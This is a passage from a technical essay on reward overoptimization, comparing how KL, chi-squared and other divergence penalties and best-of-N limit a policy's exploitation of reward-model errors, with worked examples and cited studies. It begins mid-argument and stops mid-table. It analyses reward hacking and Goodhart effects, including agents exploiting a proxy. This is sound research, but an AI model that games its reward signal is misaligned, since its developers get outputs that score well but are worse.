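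The description is accurate about the bottom of the ranking. The function −log w goes to infinity as the weight approaches zero, so reversed KL heavily penalizes removing nearly all the probability from an output. In the five-output example, it leaves more probability on the worst output than any other divergence does. But the policy still has to reach a mean score of 3, and probability left on an output that scores 0 lowers the mean. The way to make up for it that adds least to the divergence is to put more probability on the output that scores 4, where reversed KL penalizes extra weight only slightly.

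*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) calls the same property softness. Its penalty pulls the policy towards a filtered version of the current policy, which is only a heuristic guide. Reversed KL worked better there, which the paper attributes to its penalizing the policy only for discarding tokens that are plausible under the guide. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, which uses the penalty in training for mathematics, the usual KL worked better, probably because reversed KL kept the outputs more random than was useful. A penalty that permits large increases in probability can thus help or hurt, depending on whether the scores are reliable enough to follow.

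The terms "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" come from fitting a simple distribution to a fixed target, where the divergence measures the misfit. With a reward, the reference policy is only the starting point, and the score determines which outputs should gain probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes this argument and concludes that both directions of KL tend to favour concentrated policies when the penalty is weak. This holds for the five outputs, where at β = 0.1 the best policy gives the top output a probability above 0.9999 under KL and about 0.96 under reversed KL.

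Chi-squared also puts all the probability on the top output at β = 0.1, because a weight of 5 is not high enough for the faster growth of f to matter. Its advantage is with outputs that were rare to begin with. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for training on reasoning problems, treating groups of similar solutions as the options. Under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, nearly all the probability goes to the best option once the gap between it and the second-best is large enough relative to β.

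### Where best-of-N fits

Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but it has a weight curve and a divergence like any other policy. For continuous scores, the weight is N·u^(N−1), as before, with u the fraction of reference outputs that score below the given one. Its KL divergence is the mean log weight under best-of-N itself:

log N + (N − 1) × mean of log u.

Here u is the highest of N draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mean of its logarithm is −1/N. The KL divergence of best-of-N is therefore

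log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives a KL divergence of 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. For large N, each doubling adds about 0.69, so KL grows slowly even as selection becomes severe. The chi-squared divergence is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is about N/2 for large N and 31 for N = 64.

The formula assumes scores without ties, but a language model's outputs are discrete. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that for discrete outputs the formula is an upper bound, which can be loose when single outputs have substantial probability. With the five equally likely outputs above, best-of-64 almost always returns the top one, so its KL divergence is about log 5, or 1.61, roughly half of what the formula gives. As N increases further, the true value stays at about 1.61 while the formula's value keeps rising.

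Best-of-N uses only the ranks of the scores, so the divergence it comes closest to minimizing depends on how the scores are distributed. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, u equals the score and the weight is N·score^(N−1), which is exactly the weight under the best policy for a Rényi divergence of order N/(N − 1). Best-of-2 then has the linear weights of chi-squared, best-of-3 corresponds to order 1.5, and best-of-64, at order 1.016, is almost indistinguishable from KL. On the five outputs, tossing a coin between best-of-2 and best-of-3 would give a mean score of 3 and a probability of 0.42 on the top output. That probability is between those for chi-squared and KL.

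When scores are normally distributed, best-of-N and the KL penalty give different weights to outputs with extreme scores. The next table compares best-of-64 with a KL-penalized policy that has the same KL divergence, 3.17. Scores are in standard deviations above the reference mean.

| Proxy score | Weight under best-of-64 | Weight under KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 (99th percentile) | 34 | 15 |
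| 3 | 59 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 | about 1,000 |
| 5 | 64 | about 12,400 |

The penalized policy has the highest mean score possible for its KL divergence, about 2.5 compared with 2.3 for best-of-64. It achieves this by putting much more weight on extreme scores. Raising an output's score from 2.33 to 5 standard deviations multiplies its weight by hundreds under the penalized policy, but not quite by two under best-of-64. Best-of-N behaves like a quantilizer in this range, because a higher score adds almost no weight to an output that already beats nearly all others. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore expose users very differently to a reward model's largest errors.

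## What share of a score gain is error, and does the divergence change it?

Whether the choice of divergence changes the share of a score gain that is error depends on how true reward varies with proxy score. If the relation is a straight line, every divergence gives the same share, even though divergences differ in how much weight they allow on top-scored outputs.

### The rise in mean error is a covariance

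As in the first section, the rise in mean error equals the covariance of weight and error among reference-policy outputs. The same identity holds for the proxy score, so the score gain is the covariance of weight and score. Therefore

error's share of the score gain = covariance of weight and error ÷ covariance of weight and score.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves the identity for the exponential weights of the KL penalty, but it holds for weights of any shape. The identity is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where the weight is relative fitness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies that equation to each step of a simulated training run. The change in a trait at each step is the covariance of weight and trait under the current policy, and summing these changes tracks the trait over the whole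 run.

An error that is the same for every output doesn't affect this share, but the scale of the scores does. If every score were twice the true reward, the ranking would be perfect, yet half of any score gain would count as error. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore warns against comparing gaps between proxy and true reward across benchmarks that use different units. A fall in true reward, sense (c) of "amplify", doesn't depend on the units of the score.

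### The calibration curve

The covariance is easier to interpret when an output's weight depends only on its score, as it does for best-of-N (ignoring ties) and for the best policy under each penalty in the previous section. Outputs with the same score then have the same weight, so their relative probabilities and mean true reward do not change.

The calibration curve gives that mean for each score. It comes from the reference policy and the reward model alone, and for any policy whose weights depend only on the score,

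mean true reward = mean of the calibration curve over the policy's scores.

The divergence affects true reward only by changing how often each score occurs. Khalaf and colleagues use effectively the same curve, with each score replaced by its percentile among reference outputs.

### When the curve is a straight line

Suppose each extra point of score comes with b extra points of true reward on average, at every score. Any policy that reweights outputs by score alone then has a true gain of bG when its score gain is G. The remaining share of the score gain, 1 − b, is error, and the divergence does not affect that share.

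The standard case with a straight line has normally distributed true rewards and errors that are independent of each other. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, they play interchangeable roles in the score. An output that scores 4 therefore has an expected true reward of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the error's variance is 3 instead, the error behaves like the sum of three independent parts, each distributed like the true reward. The score then has four interchangeable parts, and the true reward accounts for a quarter of it. In general,

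error's share = variance of error ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of error).

The next table checks this with both variances equal to 1, for three policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy, 1.84.

| Policy | Score gain | True gain | Error's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| KL penalty (exponential weights) | 2.71 | 1.35 | 50% |
| Quantilizer keeping the top 16% | 2.15 | 1.08 | 50% |

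The choice of policy changes the size of the score gain at a given KL divergence, but half of the gain is error in every row. Stronger optimization therefore amplifies errors in sense (a) but not in senses (b) or (c). A more accurate reward model lowers the share of the gain that is error. Under these assumptions, that share is 1 minus the squared correlation between score and true reward, so it is 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and 51% at 0.7.

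Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula for the line. When true reward is normally distributed, the formula is exact for normal errors and approximate for errors of any shape that stay within narrow bounds. They describe optimization as divided between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances, and they call this effect regressional Goodhart. They point out that this effect alone cannot make true reward fall as the proxy score rises, because the line always slopes upwards.

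Normal distributions are a simplification, but a related model fits some data well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model reward optimization as using noisy comparisons to choose among outputs whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. Their formula for how true reward grows with KL divergence and training data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, for both best-of-N and exponential weights. This fit supports the assumption that true rewards are normal more than it supports any particular model of errors.

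Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a policy optimized against the proxy score with one optimized against true reward at the same β. An error of E multiplies an output's weight by e^(E/β), up to a constant, and they conclude that the loss of true reward grows as errors grow and as β shrinks. This doesn't follow from their formula when errors are independent of true reward, because the extra factor is then unrelated to true reward and both policies have the same mean true reward at every β. The errors increase KL divergence instead. When true reward and error are both normal with variance 1, the policy optimized against the proxy has twice the KL divergence of the other at the same β. If both policies stop at a KL divergence of 1.84, optimizing true reward directly raises mean true reward by 1.92, compared with 1.35 for optimizing the proxy.

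The errors' independence from true reward matters more here than their bell shape. Suppose that true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the reward model makes errors only on mediocre outputs, those with true reward between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Errors then average zero at every level of true reward, but the highest scores go mostly to overrated mediocre outputs. Expected true reward falls from 0.88 at a score of 2 to 0.45 at a score of 3 and 0.29 at a score of 4.

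### When the curve bends

Once the curve bends, policies with the same score gain can have different true rewards. In the previous section, the five outputs scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each policy raised the mean score from 2 to 3. Suppose that one of these outputs is truly worth 0 and the reward model scores the other four correctly.

| Policy | True reward if output scored 4 is worth 0 | Error's share | True reward if output scored 2 is worth 0 | Error's share |
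|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.20 | – | 1.60 | – |
| Rényi, infinite order | 1.67 | 53% | 2.33 | 27% |
| Chi-squared | 1.40 | 80% | 2.60 | 0% |
| KL | 1.16 | 104% | 2.70 | −10% |
| Total variation | 1.13 | 107% | 2.60 | 0% |
| Reversed KL | 0.94 | 126% | 2.75 | −15% |

When the reward model overrates the top output, the infinite-order and chi-squared policies still improve on the reference policy's true reward. The other three end up below it, and their error shares are above 100% because the score rose while the true reward fell. When the reward model overrates the middle output instead, every policy improves on the reference policy, and reversed KL goes from worst to best. KL and reversed KL reduce the mean error because they move probability away from the middle of the ranking. This makes the covariance between weight and error negative, so their error shares are negative.

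The first pair of columns illustrates a general rule. When two policies have the same mean score, the one whose weights accelerate more as the score rises puts more weight on both ends of the ranking and less on the middle, so its scores are more spread out. If the calibration curve is concave, meaning that each further point of score brings less true reward than the last, this spread lowers mean true reward. The infinite-order policy spreads scores least, followed by chi-squared, KL and reversed KL, so mean true reward falls in that order for any concave curve. For a convex curve, which steepens as scores rise, the order reverses. Total variation has no fixed place among chi-squared, KL and reversed KL.

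The shape of the curve also determines how true reward changes as optimization gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possibilities: true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state a theorem that these are the only possibilities for best-of-N and similar methods whenever true reward is bounded, but the theorem needs a further condition, such as a calibration curve that turns at most once. Suppose that outputs are worth 1 if their scores are in the bottom half or between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. Mean true reward then falls from 0.55 for a single draw to 0.25 for best-of-5, rises to 0.90 for best-of-100, and falls to almost zero for best-of-10,000. Developers who stop at the first peak may therefore miss a higher one, and they can't assume that true reward will stay up after it recovers.

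Khalaf and colleagues also generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, scored them with a reward model, and set true reward equal to the score except among the highest-scored summaries, where true reward fell as the score rose. As N increased, the true reward of best-of-N rose and then fell. Even when true reward fell only within the top 5% of scores, a softer version of best-of-N, tuned with access to the true reward, did about 10% better than best-of-N from roughly N = 50.

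### Errors at the top, common and rare

Errors near the top of the score ranking lower the mean true reward far more than errors near the bottom. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a reward model that misorders some outputs but leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The KL divergence at a given β is then the same whichever outputs are misordered, which isolates the effect of an error's position. At β = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a mean true reward of 0.900 when the order is correct. Reversing the order of the top 10% lowers it to 0.890. Reversing the bottom 10% lowers it by only about a millionth, because the exponential weights make the effect of the same error about 8,100 times smaller there.

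They tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks one by one. They refined some rubrics by asking what distinguished two responses from a strong model, and others by asking the same about two responses from a weaker model. On general prompts, the trained model beat a reference model 36.8% of the time with the first kind of rubric and 33.5% with the second. Using four diverse pairs of strong responses raised the win rate to 39.7%. The results fit the theory, but criteria drawn from strong responses may also improve the scoring of ordinary outputs.

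"Top" here means high in proxy score, so a terrible output that the reward model ranks first is an error at the top. Wahi computed two five-output cases that differ in how often the reference policy produces such an output. In the first, the top-scored output has a reference probability of 0.5% and a true reward of 0.10. Under exponential weights, mean true reward climbs from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Under best-of-N, it peaks at 0.68 and then approaches 0.10 as N grows. In the second case, the top-scored output is worthless and the reference policy produces it half the time, and mean true reward falls from the start under both methods.

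Distance from the reference policy is a useful warning only in the first case. There, exponential weights reach the peak only after the KL divergence passes 1, so a limit of 1 would prevent the decline. In the second case, a policy that returns only the worthless output has a KL divergence of just 0.69, so the same limit would allow it.

A high correlation between score and true reward among reference outputs doesn't rule out the first pattern. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common outputs, each with probability 0.49, and a rare one with probability 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation is 0.88, but the rare output has the lowest true value and the highest score. Best-of-4 raises mean true value from 0.74 to 0.84, and best-of-64 lowers it to 0.54.

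Correlation predicts the effect of mild optimization. When weights are linear in the score, the rise in true reward is proportional to the covariance of score and true reward, whatever the shape of the curve relating them. For small steps, all the smooth penalties give weights that are linear or nearly linear. Stronger optimization puts more weight on top-scored outputs, which have little influence on the correlation if they are rare.

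### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Researchers often discuss these failures under the name Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The calibration curve makes the first two precise.

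The **regressional** effect arises because selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus independent normal noise, which is the straight-line case above. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of theoretical problems about agents, calls this the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian estimation can correct for it. The correction removes the expected gap between score and true reward, even though individual scores remain inexact. Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure is therefore too strong.

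**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes outcomes into a range where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. A simple model may fit ordinary cases but miss terms that matter only at the extremes, or the process itself may change beyond some point, as when wind exceeds what an instrument can measure. Either cause can appear as a bend or a sudden drop at high scores on the calibration curve. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to explain most of the drops in true reward they observed. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of all the answers in its training data.

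The other two kinds involve more than selection. In **causal** Goodhart, someone intervenes on the system and breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who teaches general test-taking skills makes scores on one test a worse guide to scores on another. In **adversarial** Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

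Best-of-N only selects among outputs from a fixed reference policy, so the calibration curve already accounts for every effect that selection can have on true reward. Training changes how outputs are generated, so the old curve may then predict true reward poorly.

### Where the calibration curve stops applying

Training can change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same score. Suppose that two equally likely outputs both score 10 but have true rewards of 10 and 6, so the calibration curve gives 8 at that score. If training makes the second output three times as likely as the first, mean true reward falls to 7 with no change in score. The covariance identity still holds, because it uses each output's actual weight, but the curve no longer predicts the result. Gao and colleagues note that, similarly, some changes could increase KL divergence without raising either the proxy or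 the true reward.

Some evidence suggests that real training departs from the ideal weights. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest possible score gain at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-N, which weights outputs by score alone, came close to this limit throughout. Two common training algorithms, proximal policy optimization and its relative GRPO, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain, even after a search over their settings. Much of the trained policies' divergence therefore probably comes from changes unrelated to the score. Those changes could make true reward higher or lower than the curve predicts.

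Training can also reach outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Wahi points out that these outputs are not strictly new, because a standard language model gives some probability to every possible text. But training can make an output common even if its reference probability is one in a million. Best-of-64 would still almost never return that output, because it can raise an output's probability at most 64-fold.

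This limits what developers can learn from reference samples. The covariance identity lets them estimate the gains from exponential weights before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the score gain, although weak penalties required more. But even 10,000 samples would have only about a 1% chance of including the one-in-a-million output. If the reward model badly overrates that output, the estimate can appear to have converged without reflecting the error.

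## What can a divergence guarantee when only the average error is known?

To draw a calibration curve, developers need to know the true reward of outputs at every score, including scores that the reference policy rarely reaches. They are more likely to know how accurate the reward model is on ordinary outputs. Suppose they know only its root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the mean squared error over the reference policy's outputs. Limiting the optimized policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy then also limits the reward model's mean error on the optimized policy's outputs. Limiting KL divergence guarantees this only if developers also know something about the largest errors.

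### The Cauchy–Schwarz bound

A policy's mean error is the mean of weight times error over the reference policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. The mean squared weight is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so

mean error ≤ RMS error × √(1 + chi-squared divergence).

At a chi-squared divergence of 3, for example, the mean error is at most twice the RMS error. Applying the same inequality to the covariance of weight and error shows that the mean error rises by at most the standard deviation of the error times √(chi-squared divergence).

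The two divergences behave differently when errors are rare. Suppose a reward model overrates some outputs by 1 point and scores the rest correctly. The reference policy returns an overrated output with probability p, and the optimized policy does so half the time, so the optimized policy's mean error is 0.5 whatever p is. The table gives KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| p | RMS error | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Cauchy–Schwarz bound on mean error |
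|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 24 | 0.503 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 6.2 | 250,000 | 0.500 |

The bound is almost exact in both rows. When the overrated outputs become 10,000 times rarer, the RMS error falls by a factor of 100, but chi-squared divergence rises by a factor of about 10,000, which offsets the fall. KL divergence rises less than fourfold, so it depends only weakly on how rare the outputs were.

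### What a KL bound needs

KL divergence also gives a bound on the mean error. For any positive number λ,

mean error ≤ (KL divergence + log of the mean of e^(λ × error)) ÷ λ,

where the mean inside the logarithm is over the reference policy's outputs. Statisticians call such means exponential moments. If errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ gives a bound of σ√(2 × KL divergence).

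The RMS error does not determine the exponential moments. Overrating a one-in-a-million output by 1,000 points adds 1 to the mean squared error, the same as an error of 1 point on every output. But at λ = 1, that one overrated output adds e^1000 divided by a million to the exponential moment. Errors can be made rarer and larger while the RMS error stays the same, so if they can be arbitrarily large, a policy within any given KL limit can have any mean error.

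Capping the size of errors helps, but only slowly. The next table again uses errors of exactly 1 point and shows the largest mean error a policy can have if its divergence is at most 1.

| p | RMS error | Largest mean error, KL at most 1 | Largest mean error, chi-squared at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.0010 |

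Reducing the RMS error by a factor of 100 reduces the worst case by about the same factor under the chi-squared limit, but by a factor of less than 4 under the KL limit.

### From mean error to true reward

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also limits how much true reward a developer can lose. For any target policy that the developer would like to match, C is 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Huang, Block and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient, because it is lower when the reference policy better covers the outputs that the target favours. If 5% of reference outputs are correct, a policy that returns only those outputs, in their original proportions, has C = 20.

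Now choose the policy with the highest value of mean proxy score − β × chi-squared divergence. It does at least as well on this objective as the target. Write ε for the RMS error and D for 1 plus the optimized policy's own chi-squared divergence. Using the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to replace proxy scores with true rewards gives

target's true reward − optimized policy's true reward ≤ ε√C + βC + (ε√D − βD).

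The first term is the most the reward model can underrate the target, and the second is the penalty on the target. The bracket is the most the reward model can overrate the optimized policy, minus that policy's penalty. The bracket never exceeds ε²/(4β), however large D is, because βD grows faster than ε√D. With β = ε/(2√C), the shortfall is at most 2ε√C.

A similar argument limits how far the optimized policy's true reward can fall below the reference policy's. If the error has standard deviation σ, the fall is at most σ²/(4β), which is 0.025 when σ = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

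Under a KL penalty, the bracket has no such upper bound. In the example with p = 0.000001, the KL penalty outweighs the mean error of 0.5 only if β is above 0.08, while the chi-squared penalty outweighs it for any β above 0.000002.

No algorithm that uses only the scores and the reference policy can do much better than the chi-squared penalty in the worst case. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any such algorithm, some reward model with RMS error ε causes a shortfall of at least ε√C/4 when C is at least 16. The chi-squared penalty with the best β is therefore within a factor of 8 of the optimum. In the proof, the errors are proportional to the difference between the target's weights and the algorithm's weights, which makes them as damaging as possible.

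### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply this argument to training on a fixed set of human comparisons. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the difference between two outputs' scores is β times the difference between the best policy's log weights for those outputs. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) differs only in replacing the log weight with the weight plus its logarithm. This change corresponds to their combined chi-squared and KL penalty, described earlier.

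With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against a target is provably at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. The known guarantees for DPO depend on how well the reference policy covers every policy the model could represent, so they can be weak even when it covers the target well.

The proof assumes that both outputs in each comparison come from the reference policy, that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and that true rewards lie within a range R. It also assumes that the model can represent the best policy under the penalty and that the scores implied by the model's weights are bounded. The guarantee contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R is 5. The best β depends on C, which the developer does not know. If preferences can be cyclic, so that no scores can reproduce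 them, no guarantee can depend only on the target's coverage, even with unlimited comparisons.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a small example to show why a KL penalty is not enough. For one prompt, the reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. An excellent answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0 each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data, and all remaining answers are worth 0. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that no comparison includes the excellent answer or the bad one. In that case, the data cannot rule out a reward model that swaps their values. If training settles on that reward model, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 returns the bad answer 96% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same β, it returns the bad answer 0.35% of the time and the decent one almost always.

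Raising β above 1/(2 log n), about 0.07 here, prevents the KL policy from favouring the bad answer, but it also keeps the policy from improving where the scores are right. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, in a version with two prompts, the shortfall under such a β can be of order 1/log n, while χPO achieves 1/√n. Halving a shortfall of order 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons.

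Their experiment trained Pythia-1b, a 1-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives the percentage that won.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

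At DPO's usual setting (the first row), the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a smaller β. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, where χPO constrains the policy more tightly and keeps it closer to the reference policy, even as measured by KL divergence. The results show that χPO tolerates poor settings much better than DPO, but not that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned.

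### What coverage implies for best-of-N

No weight under best-of-N exceeds N, so the mean squared weight is also at most N and the mean error is at most ε√N. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues combine this with the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the target. Their bound on the shortfall has one term that shrinks as C/N, up to a logarithm, and another that grows as ε√N. At the best N, the bound is of order ε^(2/3), compared with ε for a chi-squared penalty. Reducing the reward model's RMS error by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces the best-of-N bound by a factor of about 100 and the chi-squared bound by a factor of 1,000.

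They also construct cases where the loss is as large as ε√N, up to a constant factor. In one such case, with N = 100 and ε = 0.05, an output with reference probability 1/200 gets the top score but is overrated by 0.5. Best-of-100 returns it about 39% of the time, so the average loss is at least 0.2.

However, the worst-case reward model is different for each N. With this reward model, the loss from the overrated output levels off at 0.5 once N is large enough that the samples almost always include that output. The √N formula therefore bounds the loss across all reward models with the same RMS error, but it doesn't predict how the loss grows with N for any one of them.

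Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the target policy does not need very uneven weights. For example, if every answer is either right or wrong, the policy that returns only correct answers in their original proportions gives them all the same weight, C. Best-of-N is then close to optimal if the developer sets N larger than C by a logarithmic factor.

### Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that applies a chi-squared penalty without any training. It has three steps:

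1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold at which the weights, (score − threshold)/β or zero if that is negative, average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through the outputs in order, accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose that five outputs score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, that 4 is the highest possible score, and that β = 1. The threshold is then 4/3. The algorithm never accepts the outputs that score 0 or 1, and it accepts those that score 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 25%, 62.5% and 100%, respectively.

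When rewards span a range R, the procedure needs roughly R/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Simulating a KL penalty in the same way can take about e^(R/β) draws. Draws beyond the required number hardly change the distribution of returned outputs, because β, rather than the number of draws N, sets the strength of the optimization. True reward may still fall slightly as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

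The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Huang, Block and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best β for each of four language models and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy for two of the language models, with the smallest reward model first.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N |
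|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism had a higher average than Best-of-N in nine of the 16 pairings and never fell below the reference policy. Best-of-N fell below the reference policy with all four language models when OASST supplied the scores. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error.

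The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because it tuned β but left N at 8,192. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well, which agrees with the theory for answers that are either right or wrong. The practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that a developer who cannot tell which N maximises true reward can set N high without much risk.

### Penalties as protection against altered rewards

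*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) offers an interpretation of a penalty that does not start from an average error. It treats the penalty as a hedge against an imaginary adversary who alters the rewards within a limited set. The policy's mean score minus the penalty is then its mean true reward under the worst alteration in the set, so the best policy under the penalty is the one with the best worst case.

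For a KL penalty, the set contains every pattern of errors for which e^(error/β) averages at most 1 under the reference policy. The worst pattern for a given policy has an error of β × log(weight) on each output, which is the amount that Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the score. For a chi-squared penalty, the set includes every pattern for which mean error + (variance of the error)/(4β) is at most zero.

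The two sets differ greatly in how much overrating they allow on rare outputs. The penalty is zero at the reference policy, so the mean error there cannot be positive, and any overrating must be offset by underrating. Suppose that a reward model underrates nearly every output by β. The KL penalty then covers overrating of up to about 13β on a one-in-a-million output, while the chi-squared penalty covers up to about 2,000β.

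The hedge sacrifices some true reward when the errors are smaller than the set allows. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) develops the same interpretation and tests it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by training policies on a deliberately altered reward and measuring them on the true one. Adding a bonus for random behaviour, which is closely related to the KL penalty, improved performance, but too large a bonus made it worse.

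### When errors miss the largest weights

All these guarantees allow for errors that sit exactly where they do most harm. The rise in mean error can be written without any inequality as

standard deviation of error × √(chi-squared divergence) × correlation between weight and error.

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound sets the correlation to 1, but the correlation for real errors can be much lower. On one GSM8K problem that Huang, Block and colleagues examined, ARMO-RM scored correct answers highest, so best-of-N was certain to succeed once N was large enough. They acknowledge that their algorithm can be too conservative in such cases, and in later tests its gains levelled off early.

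The bound can also be far too high when errors do raise scores, as in the earlier case where true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the actual rise in mean error under best-of-N with the two bounds.

| N | Actual rise | KL bound, if the developer knows the errors are normal | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
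| 64 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 70.7 |

With normal errors, the KL bound stays within a factor of about 1.6 of the true value, while the chi-squared bound at N = 10,000 is 26 times too high. A developer who relied on the chi-squared bound would stop optimizing much too early. KL divergence therefore predicts the damage poorly only when rare outputs can have errors that are large compared with the typical error.

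The chi-squared bound is easier to support by sampling than a bound that assumes normal errors. If a developer compares the reward model's scores with the true rewards for 10,000 sampled reference outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the outputs with errors have a total reference probability below about 0.0003. If no error can exceed 1 point, the RMS error is then below about 0.017, and a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 has a mean error below about 0.025. The same sample cannot establish that errors are normal far out in the tail, because outputs that far out are too rare to appear in it.

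## What changes when errors have heavy tails?

A limit on KL divergence controls the mean error only if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare enough. If a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any mean proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Limiting higher-order divergences rules out many of these policies but does not ensure that true reward rises.

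### Light and heavy tails

The normal distribution has a light tail. With a standard deviation of 1, about one value in 740 exceeds 3, and about one in a billion exceeds 6. A power law has a heavy tail. If a value exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, then one value in a thousand exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 100.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. Such a tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so the exponential distribution itself is light-tailed.

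The tail of the error distribution determines how strongly a high score indicates quality. Suppose half of all outputs have quality 1, the other half have quality 0, and errors are independent of quality. An output that scores 11 is then either good with an error of 10 or bad with an error of 11. The table gives the odds that it is good.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 11 | Score of 101 |
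|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 to 1 | about 36,000 to 1 | over 10^43 to 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
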